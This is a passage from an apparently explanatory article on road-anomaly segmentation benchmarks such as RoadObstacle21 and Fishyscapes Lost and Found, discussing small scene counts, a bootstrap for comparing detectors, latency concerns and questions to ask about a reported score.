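|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 | 13 | 0.25 | 21 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 0.9 | 31 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The 31 percent limit for RoadObstacle21 is probably too pessimistic, since its eight scenes contain 31 types of object, but a limit based on the number of images would be far too optimistic.

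The same problem affects comparisons between detectors. LARAD leads UNO on RoadAnomaly21 by 0.26 points of AP, and a few images could account for such a small difference. The benchmark's organisers could check this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw as many scenes as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, and include all frames of each scene drawn.
2. Compute the AP of both detectors on this sample and record the difference.
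3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the differences.

If the bootstrap range for the difference between two detectors' scores includes zero, it is unclear which detector is better. Using the same sample of scenes for both detectors cancels much of the variation between easy and hard scenes. If the labels are hidden, only the organisers can calculate these ranges, so they would have to publish them with the leaderboard. The ranges would still be rough for sets with very few scenes, such as RoadObstacle21.

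### From a benchmark score to a vehicle

Chan and colleagues warn against treating a score on their benchmark as certification that a detector is ready for deployment. One reason is the small samples. Another is processing time, since De Martino and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks report accuracy but not latency or energy use. SAFe has the best AP on RoadObstacle21, but it needs 7.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 107 metres.

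Faster versions exist, but their speed and accuracy may come from different settings. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD with a small backbone on an embedded computer, using images 640 pixels wide, and reached 4.26 frames per second against a target of 25. Their optimised version reached up to 75 frames per second. However, the road AP of 87.46 percent was measured on images at the full width of 2,048 pixels, so it does not measure accuracy at 640 pixels.

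### Questions to ask about a reported score

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* claims the best AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, at 75.0 percent. The table lists questions about this claim that also apply to other results.

| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Are the labels hidden? | No, the score comes from the 100 public validation images. |
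| Which pixels count? | All inlier and outlier pixels in the image, but not void. |
| What data did the detector learn from? | Cityscapes for segmentation and 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP, but no auxiliary outlier images. |
| What did people choose by hand? | Text prompts, thresholds, four mask outputs that respond to anomalies and one that follows the road. If they made these choices on the test images, the score is too high. |
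| Is a strong competitor missing? | Yes, UNO, which has 81.8 percent in the tables of Delić and colleagues. |
| Does the lead hold on another metric? | No, RPL+CoroCL has an FPR95 of 2.5 percent, compared with 11.2 percent. |
| Does it hold on another test set? | No, on Static the AP is 65.4 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for Mask2Anomaly. |
| How many independent scenes are there? | At most 12, with about seven types of object. |
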